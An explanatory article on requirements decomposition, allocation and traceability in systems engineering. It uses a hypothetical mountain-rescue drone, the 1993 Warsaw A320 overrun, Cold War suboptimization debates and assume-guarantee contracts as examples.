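# Requirements decomposition and traceability in systems engineering

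## From a need to a specification

Systems engineering is the discipline of making a product with many parts, such as an aircraft, a satellite or an air traffic control network, work as a whole. Much of the job is writing requirements, which are binding, checkable statements of what a system or part must do or be. A large program has thousands of them. The people who want the system describe their problem in general terms, but the people who build it need exact requirements for every pump and circuit board. Requirements decomposition is the work of getting from one to the other, level by level. Traceability is the record-keeping that lets an engineer follow any requirement back to the reason for it.

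A stakeholder need is what the people who will use, pay for or be affected by a system want it to achieve, in their own terms. A specification is the set of requirements that a team or contractor must meet for one system or part. The *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), defines a need as an agreed-to expectation and a requirement as an agreed-to obligation.

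Two international standards set the formal rules. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, last revised in 2023, covers the processes for the whole life of a system. Its companion, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, *Systems and software engineering* (2018), covers only requirements. ISO/IEC/IEEE have listed it as a confirmed international standard since May 2024. NASA's handbook covers much the same material in plainer language.

### A rescue drone

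In a hypothetical example, a volunteer mountain rescue service keeps finding people too late. Walkers go missing on winter nights, the search lasts until morning, and by then the cold has killed them. The stakeholder need is to find lost walkers while they are still alive. This statement of the need includes no drone or other solution. NASA's *SEH 4.0 System Design Processes*, the handbook chapter on this early work, recommends stating the problem without a solution and keeping to a single need, since two needs force a trade-off in which either may go unmet.

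The regional government agrees to pay and sets up a small program office. Its engineers go out with the rescuers and write an operating concept, an account of how people will use the system from start to finish. In it, two volunteers drive to the end of the valley road and launch a drone, which flies back and forth over the hillside with a heat-sensing camera. When a warm shape appears on a tablet, one of them radios the position to a party on foot. NASA wants such accounts to cover malfunctions and bad conditions as well as normal operation, because thinking these through often exposes functions that everyone had overlooked. Here, someone asks what happens when the drone loses its radio link behind a ridge, and the team realizes that the drone must be able to find its own way home, a function nobody had listed.

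After the operating concept, the office writes system requirements. The 2015 edition of 15288 describes a system requirement as turning the user's view of desired capabilities into a technical view of a solution, as quoted in *System Requirement (glossary)* in the Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK), an online reference work. For the drone, the office writes about a hundred requirements, including "The drone system shall search 2 square kilometers of open ground in no more than 40 minutes" and "The drone system shall operate at air temperatures from −15 °C to 30 °C", and then hires a manufacturer.

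The manufacturer's engineers choose a camera that sees a strip 100 meters wide. To cover 2 square kilometers, the drone must fly 20 kilometers, and to do that in 40 minutes it must fly at 30 kilometers per hour. That speed is a derived requirement, which nobody asked for directly but which engineers infer from a higher requirement or a design choice. If the camera saw a wider strip, the drone could fly more slowly. At 30 kilometers per hour the drone draws 540 watts, so the search uses 360 watt-hours. The engineers add 60 watt-hours for the flight out and back and assign the total of 420 to the battery. This step is called allocation, and dividing such numbers among many parts takes specialized skill.

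The power team then buys the battery from an outside company. The contract contains a two-page specification that calls for at least 420 watt-hours, a mass of no more than 2.2 kilograms, and a certain connector. The battery company's engineers have never met a rescuer, which usually does no harm.

The work then moves back up through the levels. The battery company tests its pack and ships it. The power team fits the pack and tests the power system. The manufacturer joins the subsystems, which is called integration, and flies the whole drone to test it against the system specification. The program office accepts delivery, and the volunteers take the drone up the hill.

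### The V and the specification tree

Engineers draw the path from user needs to a finished system as a V. Kevin Forsberg and Harold Mooz introduced the drawing in 1991, and SEBoK's *Vee (V) Model (glossary)* (2024) keeps their description, with user needs at the upper left and a user-validated system at the upper right. The left arm goes down through increasingly detailed specifications to the individual parts at the bottom, and the right arm goes up through assembly and testing. Engineers test each level on the right against the document at the same height on the left. Verification means checking that a product meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need in the conditions of use.

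Proponents of the V model know it is a simplification. In *Vee Life Cycle Model*, Fairley, Forsberg and colleagues class it among the sequential, mostly pre-specified ways of running a project, in contrast to agile methods, where a customer's representative sits in the development team. They add a vertical arrow to the diagram to show developers going back to users during development, not just at the end. They warn that a project that doesn't properly understand user needs may build a system that solves the wrong problem.

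The documents on the left arm form a specification tree, with one system specification at the root and a branch for each part. In NASA's description, the approved requirements of one level become the high-level requirements of the next, and the process repeats. Here is one path down the tree for the drone.

| Level | Document | Who writes it | Who signs it | Sample line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Needs and operating concept | Program office, with the rescuers | Rescue service and program office | Find lost walkers while they are alive |
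| System | System specification | Program office | Program office and manufacturer, after review by the rescuers | Search 2 km² in 40 minutes |
| Subsystem | Power specification | Manufacturer's systems engineers | Manufacturer's chief engineer and power team | Supply 540 W throughout the search |
| Part | Battery specification | Power team | Manufacturer's buyer and battery company | Deliver at least 420 Wh |

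Once the responsible people sign a draft of the requirements or design, it becomes a baseline, which can be altered only by a controlled change. Without baselines, the airframe team might design around last month's battery weight while the power team works from this month's. NASA's *Systems Engineering Handbook* distinguishes four, established as the design matures. The functional baseline fixes what the whole system must do and how engineers will verify it. The allocated baseline does the same for each major item, typically at the preliminary design review. The product baseline records the detailed design, approved at the critical design review. The as-deployed baseline is set last, at the operational readiness review, once the documents include every change and the system is ready for use.

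Users have less control over these documents as the detail increases. According to *Systems Engineering Fundamentals*, a textbook from the US Defense Acquisition University, customers or their representatives control the operational requirements and usually the system concept. The program office normally controls the functional baseline. The program office, the producer or a logistics agent may control the more detailed documents. This is reasonable because a mountain rescuer has little to contribute to decisions about connectors, but it means that the people who approve the battery specification may have no experience of searching for a lost walker.

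### A well-formed requirement

Each team works from the document it receives, so the wording matters. NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement*, a checklist at the back of the handbook, begins with three verbs: "shall" marks a requirement, "will" a fact or a declaration of purpose, and "should" a goal. A contractor has to meet the "shall" statements, while the others are only information.

Suppose a rescuer drafts this requirement for the drone: "The drone should be light and the operator should be able to set it up quickly using the folding arms." It contains two statements, so a tester could not record a single pass or fail. "Light" and "quickly" are on NASA's list of unverifiable words, which also includes "adequate", "robust", "user-friendly" and most words ending in "-ly" or "-ize". The part about the operator describes how the drone is operated, which belongs in the operating concept.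 The folding arms are a design choice, and naming them rules out alternatives such as detachable arms, which might be faster. A better version has two requirements: "The drone system shall be ready for launch no more than 5 minutes after removal from its case" and "The drone system, in its case, shall have a mass of no more than 12 kilograms."

A requirement belongs in the specification only if it is necessary. NASA asks the writer to consider the worst that could happen if the requirement were missing, and whether its parent requirement really depends on it. For a tolerance, the writer considers the worst that could happen if it were doubled or tripled. Every needless requirement costs money because someone has to design for it and test it.

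Making a requirement checkable usually means putting numbers on it, and one requirement tends to become several. NASA's example is a thrust vector controller, the mechanism that swivels a rocket engine to steer. The initial requirement is only that it shall provide vehicle control about the pitch and yaw axes. The design version has four requirements: a maximum swivel of 9 degrees, a maximum rate of 5 degrees per second, a force of 40,000 pounds and a frequency response of 20 hertz, each with its own tolerance.

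The rule against design is harder to apply than it looks. INCOSE allows an exception where there is a rationale for constraining the design, and also insists that the detail suit the level. The level decides most cases. To the program office, 420 watt-hours is a design matter that doesn't belong in the system specification, but to the battery company it is what the customer wants. A design decision at one level becomes a requirement at the next, so a specification for a part always contains engineering judgment from the level above, which may be right or wrong. Katz, Wheatcraft and Ryan write in *System Requirements Definition* that every requirement represents an engineering decision.

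The guides strongly recommend recording the rationale beside each requirement. One sample requirement in Katz and colleagues is that a coffee maker shall have an operational life of at least three years. According to its rationale, this means about 1,000 hours of use, enough to last through the warranty. A supplier of heating elements who sees only "three years" could reasonably design for far more or far less use. The rationale should also include assumptions, which NASA wants the team to confirm before the document becomes a baseline.

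INCOSE lists nine characteristics for an individual requirement and six more for a set of requirements. For example, a set should be complete, and it should be possible to show that meeting it will meet the need. ISO/IEC/IEEE likewise separate two checks: whether the requirements are well formed, and whether they define the system that the stakeholders intended. A reviewer with a checklist can do most of the first check at a desk, but the second requires someone who knows the conditions in which the system will be used.

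### How every part can pass and the need be missed

On a large program such a person is rarely present. NASA observes that the customer changes with the level. For an engineer three or four levels down, it may be the leader of the team that builds the part into something larger. The battery company's customer is the power team, the power team's customer is the manufacturer's systems group, and each tries to satisfy the document directly above it. If every document faithfully and completely translates the one above, satisfying each of them satisfies the rescuers. But if one translation is bad, everyone below it can do excellent work on the wrong thing and pass every test. NASA advises teams not to rely solely on the requirements they receive and to keep talking to the stakeholders. That is sound advice, but it is hard to follow for a subcontractor with a fixed price and a two-page specification.

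A need can get lost in four ways, and the drone could suffer any of them.

Engineers can lose a requirement when they break a system specification into lower-level ones. The system specification requires the drone to operate at −15 °C, but the power team leaves out the temperature when it copies figures into the battery specification. The battery company tests at room temperature, as its contract permits, and the pack delivers its 420 watt-hours. At −15 °C it delivers 280, and the drone returns with more than a third of the hillside unsearched. A test flight in the cold would have revealed the problem, but the manufacturer flies its tests in June and relies on suppliers' certificates to show that the temperature requirement is met. A trace link is a recorded connection between a requirement and its source, its lower-level requirements, its design or its test. Trace links exist largely to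 catch this kind of omission.

In other cases the requirement reaches the right team, but nobody checks it. The system specification states that the tablet shall respond to an operator wearing winter gloves. The requirement is well formed, but the test plan has no entry for it, and the testers work indoors with bare hands. NASA recommends a matrix that lists every "shall" with its source and the way engineers will verify it. A missing test is easy to spot in such a matrix, but a weak one is not.

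A requirement can also be wrong from the start. The camera specification calls for detecting a person-sized object 10 °C warmer than the ground, and the camera does so every time. But a walker who has lain for five hours in a padded jacket may be only 3 °C warmer on the outside than the snow. The 10 °C figure rested on a false environment assumption. An environment assumption is a statement about the world outside the system that must be true for the specification to meet the need. Careful work further down the requirements tree would not fix the mistake, because every lower-level document is consistent with it. Only someone who knows how lost walkers look through a heat-sensing camera could have caught it, and they needed to see the specification before it was signed.

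A requirement can also be correct at first and go out of date. For example, two years into the project, the rescue service might take over a neighboring valley, most of it under dense pine plantation, where a heat-sensing camera sees mainly treetops. The system specification would still be written for "open ground". Changing it means reopening a baseline, which brings new costs for the manufacturer and its suppliers, and NASA's process requires approval from both the stakeholders and the technical team. This control spares the battery company from having to meet a new target every month, but it also keeps the outdated requirement in force until someone with the authority to reopen the baseline learns about the new terrain.

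## How a requirement is divided among parts

The battery that failed in the cold met its specification. The power team had introduced a gap in that specification when it split a larger requirement into smaller ones. Engineers usually break the system's job into functions first, then assign the functions to parts, divide the numerical requirements among those parts, and write down the new requirements that their design choices have created. They also keep some margin because some of their estimates will be wrong.

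### From functions to parts

A functional breakdown starts with what the system must do and leaves the hardware for later. A drone's search of a hillside at night breaks down into flying a pattern over it, sensing heat, showing the picture to the operator, reporting the position of any warm shape, and returning. Each of these functions breaks down further. To report a position, the drone needs data on its own location, the direction of its camera, the height of the ground, and the time it took the picture.

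The satellite receiver, camera mount, terrain map and onboard clock all contribute to the position report, and four different teams may build them. An engineer who started from a parts list (airframe, motors, battery, camera, radio) could assign a team to every part and might never notice that nobody was responsible for the position report. To catch such gaps, systems engineers often draw a grid with functions down the side and parts across the top. An empty row marks a function that no part performs, and an empty column marks a part that should be justified or removed.

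How engineers pass a requirement down to the parts depends on its content. They copy some requirements unchanged, such as the −15 °C limit, which applies to the battery, the camera and the radio. They divide others among the parts, such as the 12-kilogram limit on the drone in its case. They convert others into a different quantity, such as the drone's search rate, which became a number of watt-hours for the battery.

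### Rules for dividing a number

A mass requirement is easy to divide among parts because their masses add up to the mass of the whole. Energy works the same way, but other quantities need different rules.

Reliability is the probability that something works for a stated time under stated conditions. If the drone needs every one of its subsystems to finish a search, and the subsystems fail independently of one another, the reliability of the whole is the product of the reliabilities of the parts:

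R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

In a series system, every part must work for the whole to work. Suppose the drone has five subsystems and the program office wants it to finish 95 in 100 searches without a breakdown. If the requirement is split equally, each subsystem needs a reliability of about 0.99, the fifth root of 0.95. The propulsion team then has to divide its 0.99 among four motors, so each motor needs about 0.9975. The drone can therefore fail in one search in 20, but each motor can fail in only one in 400. To demonstrate that reliability with 90 percent confidence, the motor company would need about 920 trials in a row without a failure. Requirements for small parts often become impossible to test directly, so engineers rely on analysis or the part's past record.

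An equal split is seldom the cheapest one. If the best available camera reaches only 0.97, the other four subsystems must each reach 0.9948, which means about half as many failures as an equal split would allow. Whether to accept that or pay for a better camera depends on what each would cost. Economists usually recommend adjusting the allocation until the last dollar spent on any part brings the same improvement in the whole. In *A Mathematical Note on Sub-Optimization*, Marshall (1953) proved, for a simple case, the theorem behind a "Golden Rule" of this sort for allocating scarce resources.

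Duplicating a part changes the reliability formula. If either of two radios is enough and each has reliability R, both fail with probability (1 − R)², so two radios with a reliability of 0.9 each have a combined reliability of 0.99. This holds only if the radios fail independently, and a cold night that disables one may well disable the other.

Availability is the share of time that a system is ready for use, or uptime divided by total time. If a system runs for an average of M hours between failures and takes an average of D hours to restore, then

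A = M / (M + D)

A system that runs 40 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to repair is available 80 percent of the time. So is one that runs 12 hours between failures and takes 3 hours to repair. The availability requirement fixes only the ratio of running time to repair time, so someone has to decide how much of the job goes to the designers, who control the time between failures, and how much goes to the mechanics and the supply of spares, which determine the repair time.

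Errors have their own rule. When several independent errors, each of which averages out to zero, combine into one, the typical size of the total is the square root of the sum of the squares:

e = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²)

Independent errors of 3 meters and 4 meters combine to 5 meters, not 7, because a large error from one source seldom coincides with a large error in the same direction from the other. If one gust of wind causes both errors, the total may well be 7. A constant error, such as the error from a camera mounted slightly crooked, doesn't average out either, so engineers have to remove it by calibration or add it separately.

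### A budget with an overrun

The drone's position report illustrates a budget. Suppose the system specification allows a root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error) of 15 meters, because that is about as far as a party on foot can see with headlamps in falling snow. The drone flies 120 meters above the ground. The manufacturer's chief engineer gives each of the four sources of error an allowance and keeps a reserve.

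| Source of error | First allocation (m) | Measured (m) | Revised allocation (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite receiver | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Camera mount | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Terrain map | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Timing of picture and position | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reserve | 6.7 | – | 2.8 |
| Combined | 15 | 14.7 | 15 |

The four allowances add up to 26 meters, but their squares add up to 180, which has a square root of 13.4. The square of the 15-meter limit is 225, which leaves 45 for the reserve. The square root of 45 is the 6.7 in the table.

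Then the mount team reports an error of 11 meters instead of 8. Its squared error is over the allowance by 121 minus 64, or 57, which is more than the whole reserve. But the receiver's error is 4 meters against an allowance of 6, which frees 36 minus 16, or 20. The chief engineer takes those 20 from the receiver team and the other 37 from the reserve, so the report's error stays under 15 meters and nobody has to redesign anything.

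The squares also show where more work would help most. Cutting the mount's error from 11 meters to 10 would free 21 square meters, while a perfect clock would free only 16. Reducing the smallest error in a budget usually helps little.

The table doesn't show one drawback of this trade. The receiver team measured its 4-meter error in an open field. In a steep valley, where rock blocks half the satellites, the error might go back up to 6 meters, and with the larger allowance for the mount the total would then be 15.4 meters. A 6-meter receiver was fine under the first allocation but now breaks the requirement. The receiver team needs to know that the mount's larger allowance depends on the receiver's spare performance.

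The chief engineer could instead have ordered the drone to fly lower. At 100 meters, the mount's error shrinks from 11 meters to about 9. But the camera's strip also narrows, from 100 meters to 83, so the drone has to fly 24 kilometers instead of 20 and reach 36 kilometers per hour to finish in time. If that speed takes 600 watts, the search uses 400 watt-hours instead of 360. With the flight out and back, the drone needs 460 watt-hours, but the battery specification requires only 420 because the engineers who wrote it added up the expected uses and left no margin. Correcting the position error this way would therefore require more capacity from the battery company, which doesn't know that the drone carries a camera.

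Reserves like the one in the table tend to be large early on, when most of the numbers are guesses, and to shrink as measurements replace them. Who holds the reserves also matters. If each of five teams adds 10 percent to its own estimate without disclosing it, the drone is heavier or more expensive than it needs to be, and the chief engineer can't move the padding to where it would help.

### The model behind a threshold

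The mount team's specification gives an angle instead of the 8-meter figure, because an angle is what the mount controls. At a height of 120 meters, an error of 3.8 degrees shifts the reported position by about 8 meters, so the derived requirement is 3.8 degrees. The geometric model behind this limit assumes that the height stays at 120 meters. If the drone crosses a gully and the ground drops to 240 meters below it, the same 3.8-degree error shifts the reported position by about 16 meters. The mount still meets its specification, but its error alone is enough to make the position report fail its requirement.

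Nearly every derived threshold comes from a model like this, which may be a line of algebra or a large simulation. The model includes assumptions about all the other parts and about how people will use the system. When those assumptions are wrong, a part can pass while the whole system fails, or a part can fail while the whole system passes. The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, described a case of the second kind in a March 2016 briefing.

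The Gray Eagle, a large reconnaissance drone flown by the US Army, reached only about 30 percent of its reliability threshold. Yet according to the briefing, it met its requirement to be available 80 percent of the time, which the threshold was meant to secure. Figures from a later test show how this can happen. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reported in 2015 that the Gray Eagle averaged 23 hours between system aborts, against a requirement of 42, and was available 87.4 percent of the time. The office credited quick repairs and redundancy, along with the high availability itself, with letting operators meet their requirements.

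In the simple formula for availability, those two measurements imply an average outage of about 3.3 hours. With outages that short, 13 hours between aborts would be enough for 80 percent availability. A threshold of 42 hours matches 80 percent only if the average outage lasts 10.5 hours. The Army's actual calculation was surely more elaborate, since a unit with several aircraft can replace one that breaks down, but anyone who sets a reliability threshold to secure availability still has to guess how fast the repair crews will work. Here the crews and the spare equipment made up for the breakdowns.

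The test office's own figures don't quite agree, however. The 2015 report gives an availability of 76 percent for the 2012 initial operational test, short of 80 percent. If the briefing was describing that test, "met" is too generous. Even so, availability missed by only 4 percentage points while reliability missed by 70 percent, so the link between the two was much looser than the threshold implied.

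The reliability number was still useful. At 23 hours between aborts, a fleet has about 43 aborts in 1,000 hours, and at 42 hours it has about 24. Each extra abort means more work for the mechanics, and it may come while soldiers on the ground are relying on the drone's video. A high availability figure doesn't reflect these effects. If the Army cared about interrupted missions as well as availability, it needed a separate requirement for each, with its own reasoning.

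The same briefing described a different sort of failure, involving the combat system of the Navy's Virginia-class attack submarines. The system had a localization requirement for torpedo attacks, but performance against it correlated poorly with hits. Unlike the Gray Eagle's threshold, which measured something that mattered but was set at a doubtful level, this requirement measured a quantity that was a poor guide to the result, so making the threshold stricter or looser would have done little good.

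A plausible reason is that a modern torpedo searches for its target with its own sonar once it gets close. Suppose the crew's estimate of the target's position is off by 1,000 yards. If the error lies along the torpedo's path, the torpedo may run a little longer and still find the ship, but if the error lies to one side, it may pass by without detecting anything. Both errors count the same under a requirement that measures only the distance between the estimated and true positions. Finding this problem requires comparing the localization figures with the results of actual shots.

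### Hitch on suboptimization

A team may stop once it has met every threshold, but many teams also have a goal, such as the lowest mass or the fewest rejects, and keep working toward it. Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, worried about such goals in the early 1950s. Hitch (1953), in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, argued that analysts calculated with great care but gave very little thought to the criterion, the measure they used to compare options, and tended to adopt the first plausible one that came to mind. He wrote that calculating an exact answer with the wrong criterion amounts to answering the wrong question.

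Three years later, in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, Hitch (1956) gave an example from antisubmarine warfare. He was responding to a suggestion, made in a talk, that a convoy's screen of escort ships be judged by the probability that it keeps enemy submarines from getting through. Hitch pointed out that the surest way to minimize penetrations is probably to keep all the ships in harbor. If the analyst rules that out, extremely dense screens score best. Dense screens need more escorts, so fewer screens can be formed, and enough shipping may not be able to cross the Atlantic. The criterion doesn't measure whether the escorts serve their purpose, which is to keep war shipping moving.

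Hitch concluded that the criterion for a low-level problem has to be consistent with the criterion for the level above, and that an analyst should distrust any criterion that needs one added constraint after another to keep it from giving absurd answers. He also warned against finding the best formation for attacking submarines and the best one for defending ships, then somehow combining them. An analyst has to put both purposes on a common scale or look for a formation that is nearly the best for each, which the analyst may not have considered at first.

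The rescue drone's camera team could make the same mistake. If its only goal is the best chance of spotting a walker in the strip below, the team will want to fly at 60 meters instead of 120. Suppose that raises the chance from 80 percent to 95. The strip is then half as wide, so at the same speed the drone covers half the hillside in its 40 minutes. If the walker is equally likely to be anywhere on the hillside, the chance of finding him falls from 80 percent to about 48.

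*Combat Problems, Weapon Systems, and the Theory of Allocation* starts from Hitch's remark that economic theory was the only discipline that had tried to explore how lower and higher criteria relate. The economists' standard example is a factory that burns soft coal because it is cheap, while the smoke raises the neighbors' laundry and doctors' bills. McKean's *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* (1953) applied this idea to departments within a firm, and defined suboptimization as a choice among a fairly narrow set of options by some level of management below the top. In his example, a delivery department looks for the cheapest way to get machine parts to customers within 48 hours. Using the firm's own trucks might have two effects that don't appear in the department's accounts. It might raise another department's freight bill, because the goods left over no longer fill a railroad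 car, and it might provide free advertising on the sides of the trucks.

RAND had made an error of this kind itself. *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, a history from the Washington defense think tank CSBA, describes a 1950 RAND study that compared at least 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers for a single atomic strike on the Soviet Union. The study ranked them by damage done for a fixed cost, damage per pound of aircraft lost, and damage per aircrew lost. The best bomber was a 107,000-pound turboprop by the first two measures and a 170,000-pound turboprop by the third. The Air Force rejected the advice and bought jets.

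Critics at the Air University objected that the study assigned no value to bombers that survived the first strike and could fly again. The study also assumed a small budget, which was reasonable in March 1950 but badly out of date after the Korean War began that June. But the ratios would have been risky in any year. McKean later illustrated the problem with invented figures. A force that destroys 10 targets for $1 billion has a better ratio than one that destroys 200 for $50 billion, but the cheaper force might "merely invite and lose a war inexpensively". In *Analytic Criteria*, CSBA concludes that the Air Force was right.

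None of these economists thought that engineers or planners could avoid dividing problems up. Hitch called such "factoring" inevitable in *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis* (1955), and in his comment on Koopman he insisted that an analyst who cuts a problem down to a workable size can still reach valid conclusions. But Acquisition Talk's *Origins of weapon systems stovepiping* (2020) explains that a planner who splits a problem into independent pieces assumes that the best answers to the pieces add up to the best answer to the whole. Planners rarely state this assumption, and it depends on there being no spillovers, meaning effects of one piece on another. Computer scientists have since worked out formal conditions for a related question, which is when parts that meet their specifications guarantee that the whole meets its own.

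McKean advised a department to use the criterion that the top executives would choose if they examined the department's problem themselves. He knew this was hard to do from a lower level, and he thought prices might help. The Navy had begun to sell clothing and printing to military units instead of handing them out free, so that the units would take the cost into account. He reasoned that soldiers who buy their uniforms from an allowance will look after them much as the Defense Department would wish. If they also had to buy their rifles and hand grenades from that allowance, they might make choices the Defense Department would not want.

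## When meeting every part guarantees the whole

McKean wanted each department to choose as the top executives would, but he had no sure way to make that happen. Requirements are easier to reason about than choices because a part either meets a requirement or doesn't. Whether meeting a set of requirements guarantees meeting a larger one is therefore a question of logic. The software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson answered it in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997) and, with Carl and Elsa Gunter, condensed their answer in *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications* (2000).

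### World, specification and requirement

The central condition fits on one line:

W, S ⊢ R

The requirement R describes what people want to be true in the world once the system is in use. The specification S describes what the machine must do. W, for "world", is the set of assumptions about the environment. The symbol ⊢ means that R can be proved from W and S.

*Terminology*, a list of definitions from the 1997 paper used in a University of Waterloo software course, distinguishes W, R and S by grammatical mood. W is in the indicative because it describes the environment as it would be without the machine or in spite of it. R and S are in the optative, the mood of wishes. A contractor can promise to make S true, but the truth of W doesn't depend on the project's work.

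The rescue drone's camera shows why W is necessary. R is about lost walkers, but no camera can sense that a person is lost, so S can refer only to warm objects. W has to connect the two. Here, W was the assumption that a walker is always at least 10 °C warmer than the ground. That assumption was false, although the proof that relied on it was valid. Zave makes a stronger claim in *Foundations of Requirements Engineering*, writing that the environment is the only thing that matters in requirements.

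The reference model adds a matching condition for the builders: the program P, running on the computer M, must be enough to prove S. Because S links the two proofs, programmers can do their half without knowing anything about walkers, but they are also unlikely to notice when W is wrong.

### Warsaw, 1993

On September 14, 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an earth embankment. One of the two pilots and one passenger died.

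The A320 slows down on the runway in three ways. Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that rise to destroy lift and press the aircraft onto its wheels. Thrust reversers turn the engines' thrust forward, and the wheels have brakes. Spoilers or reversers that open fully in the air can bring an aircraft down, so the designers made both depend on signs that it had landed. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions. For the spoilers, they amount to this:

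- R: When the pilots have selected the spoilers, they extend if the aircraft is on the runway and stay closed if it is in the air.
- S: When the pilots have selected the spoilers, they extend if both main landing gear legs are compressed, which takes a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each, or if the wheels on both legs are turning faster than 72 knots. Otherwise they stay closed.
- W: An aircraft on the runway has both legs compressed or both sets of wheels turning that fast, and an aircraft in the air has neither.

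W and S together prove R. The reversers had a stricter condition, since only compression of both legs would release them.

Pilots who had just landed warned of windshear, a sudden change of wind, and the tower reported a wind from ahead and to the right. The crew added about 20 knots to their speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed in windshear, and lowered the right wing against the crosswind. But a cold front was crossing the airport, and the wind had shifted to come from behind the plane. At touchdown the tailwind was 18 knots, above the limit of 10.

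| Time (UTC) | Distance from start of runway (m) | Ground speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 | 170 | Right main wheels touch |
| 15:33:52 | 1,113 | 164 | Crew have selected full reverse thrust |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 | 154 | Left leg compresses |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 | 148 | Spoilers fully extended |
| 15:34:02 | 1,900 | 132 | Reversers at full power |
| 15:34:19 | 2,800 | 72 | End of runway |
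| 15:34:22 | 2,890 | 58 | Aircraft hits embankment |

For nine seconds the pilots considered the aircraft to be on the runway, but it did not meet the specification's conditions for having landed. The wings were still carrying much of the weight, so the left leg did not compress. The wheel-speed condition was not met either, because the tires were riding on a film of water, probably from the start. The two conditions are not independent ways of detecting a landing, because extra speed on a wet runway both keeps weight on the wings and helps the tires to skim. The spoilers would have pushed the weight onto the legs, but they could not open until the weight was there.

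The aircraft had no fault, and the spoilers and reversers worked as soon as their conditions were met. The delay used up 755 meters, more than a quarter of the runway. At 2.1 meters per second squared, the average deceleration the commission calculated for the rollout, an aircraft needs about 1,820 meters to stop from 170 knots. This one had 2,030 meters left when its right wheels touched down. Immediate braking might well have stopped it in time, though tires grip poorly while the wings are still carrying the weight.

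The commission gave the crew's decisions and actions as the cause. The crew could have seen the tailwind on their instruments and gone around for another attempt. The commission listed the braking design and gaps in the operations manual as contributing factors. Höhl and Ladkin (1997) checked, for each pair of events in the report, whether one would have happened without the other. They thought the many commentators who treated the braking logic as the main cause were probably wrong. They also found that the commission's conclusions left out two necessary causes, the runway surface and the embankment that the airport authority had built for radio equipment.

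W was false that afternoon, whoever was to blame. It included the assumption that pilots land in a way that quickly puts weight on both legs, and a procedure in the airline's own manual helped make that untrue. The commission recommended that Airbus look into an emergency override for the spoilers and reversers. An override would help in a landing like this one, but R would then depend on the new assumption that no pilot ever uses it in the air.

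### Contracts between suppliers

When several companies build a system, each company's part is in the environment of the others' parts. The battery company's specification (S) is therefore part of the assumptions about the world (W) on which the motor company relies. Computer scientists handle this with assume-guarantee contracts.

A contract is a pair (A, G), where the assumption A is what the surroundings must provide and the guarantee G is what the part then does. A part implements the contract if it delivers G in all surroundings that satisfy A. If the surroundings violate A, the supplier has no obligation under the contract. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, trace the idea to methods for proving programs correct, which attach one condition to the start of a piece of code and another to its end. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) had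 already built a general mathematical model of contracts that could cover function as well as other properties, such as timing or energy.

Suppose that, after the failure in the cold, the drone's power team orders an insulating jacket for the battery from a second company, bringing the number of contracts to three.

| Contract | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Power system | Air at −15 °C or above; battery at 20 °C at launch | At least 420 Wh |
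| Jacket | Air at −15 °C or above; battery at 20 °C at launch | Battery stays at 5 °C or above throughout the flight |
| Battery | Battery at 5 °C or above | At least 420 Wh |

Composition is the operation that works out the contract for two parts joined together. The combined guarantee is everything that both suppliers guarantee. The combined assumption is whatever the two parts need that they don't supply to each other. Here the jacket supplies the 5 °C, so only the air temperature and the warm start remain. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the general rule for any number of parts, which for two comes to:

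G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ not (G₁ ∩ G₂)

Each letter stands for a set of possible behaviors, and each G already includes every behavior in which its own assumption fails. The last term in A covers cases in which a supplier breaks its guarantee. The combined contract doesn't have to exclude those cases because they can't arise if both suppliers meet their guarantees, so the 5 °C condition is no longer needed.

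One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. In symbols, (A₂, G₂) refines (A₁, G₁) if A₂ ⊇ A₁ and G₂ ⊆ G₁. The combined contract for the jacket and battery refines the one for the power system, so any jacket and any battery that meet their own contracts will give the drone its 420 watt-hours. A failed check can expose a missing assumption. Suppose the power team's first draft had made assumptions only about the air temperature. The combined contract also assumes a warm battery at launch, so it would not have refined the draft, and someone would have had to ask the rescuers whether they could keep the battery in a heated car.

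Now suppose the battery company develops a cell that delivers 430 watt-hours at any temperature down to 0 °C. The new contract assumes less and guarantees more, so the company can switch without asking anyone. So can the jacket company if it finds a material that keeps the battery at 8 °C. If both switch at once, the drone still works. The air is no colder than the jacket company assumed, so the battery stays as warm as the battery company assumed, and the drone gets its energy. In general, if each new contract refines the old one, the new combination refines the old combination. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) shows this for two parts. Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, call this way of working independent design.

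By contrast, a cell that delivers 450 watt-hours but only above 10 °C looks better on a data sheet but isn't a refinement, because it assumes more. The jacket guarantees only 5 °C, so on a cold night the battery company's guarantee would not apply. A buyer whose specification lists watt-hours but not temperature would probably accept the cell.

The same algebra can derive the contract for a missing part. Given the contracts for the power system and the battery, an operation called the quotient produces the least demanding contract for a jacket that would let the system meet its own. Incer and colleagues wrote the software Pacti to compute such results. Pacti also rejects certain circular dependencies. If the jacket had an electric heater that ran off the battery, the jacket would depend on the battery's energy and the battery on the jacket's warmth, so neither guarantee could be established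 first.

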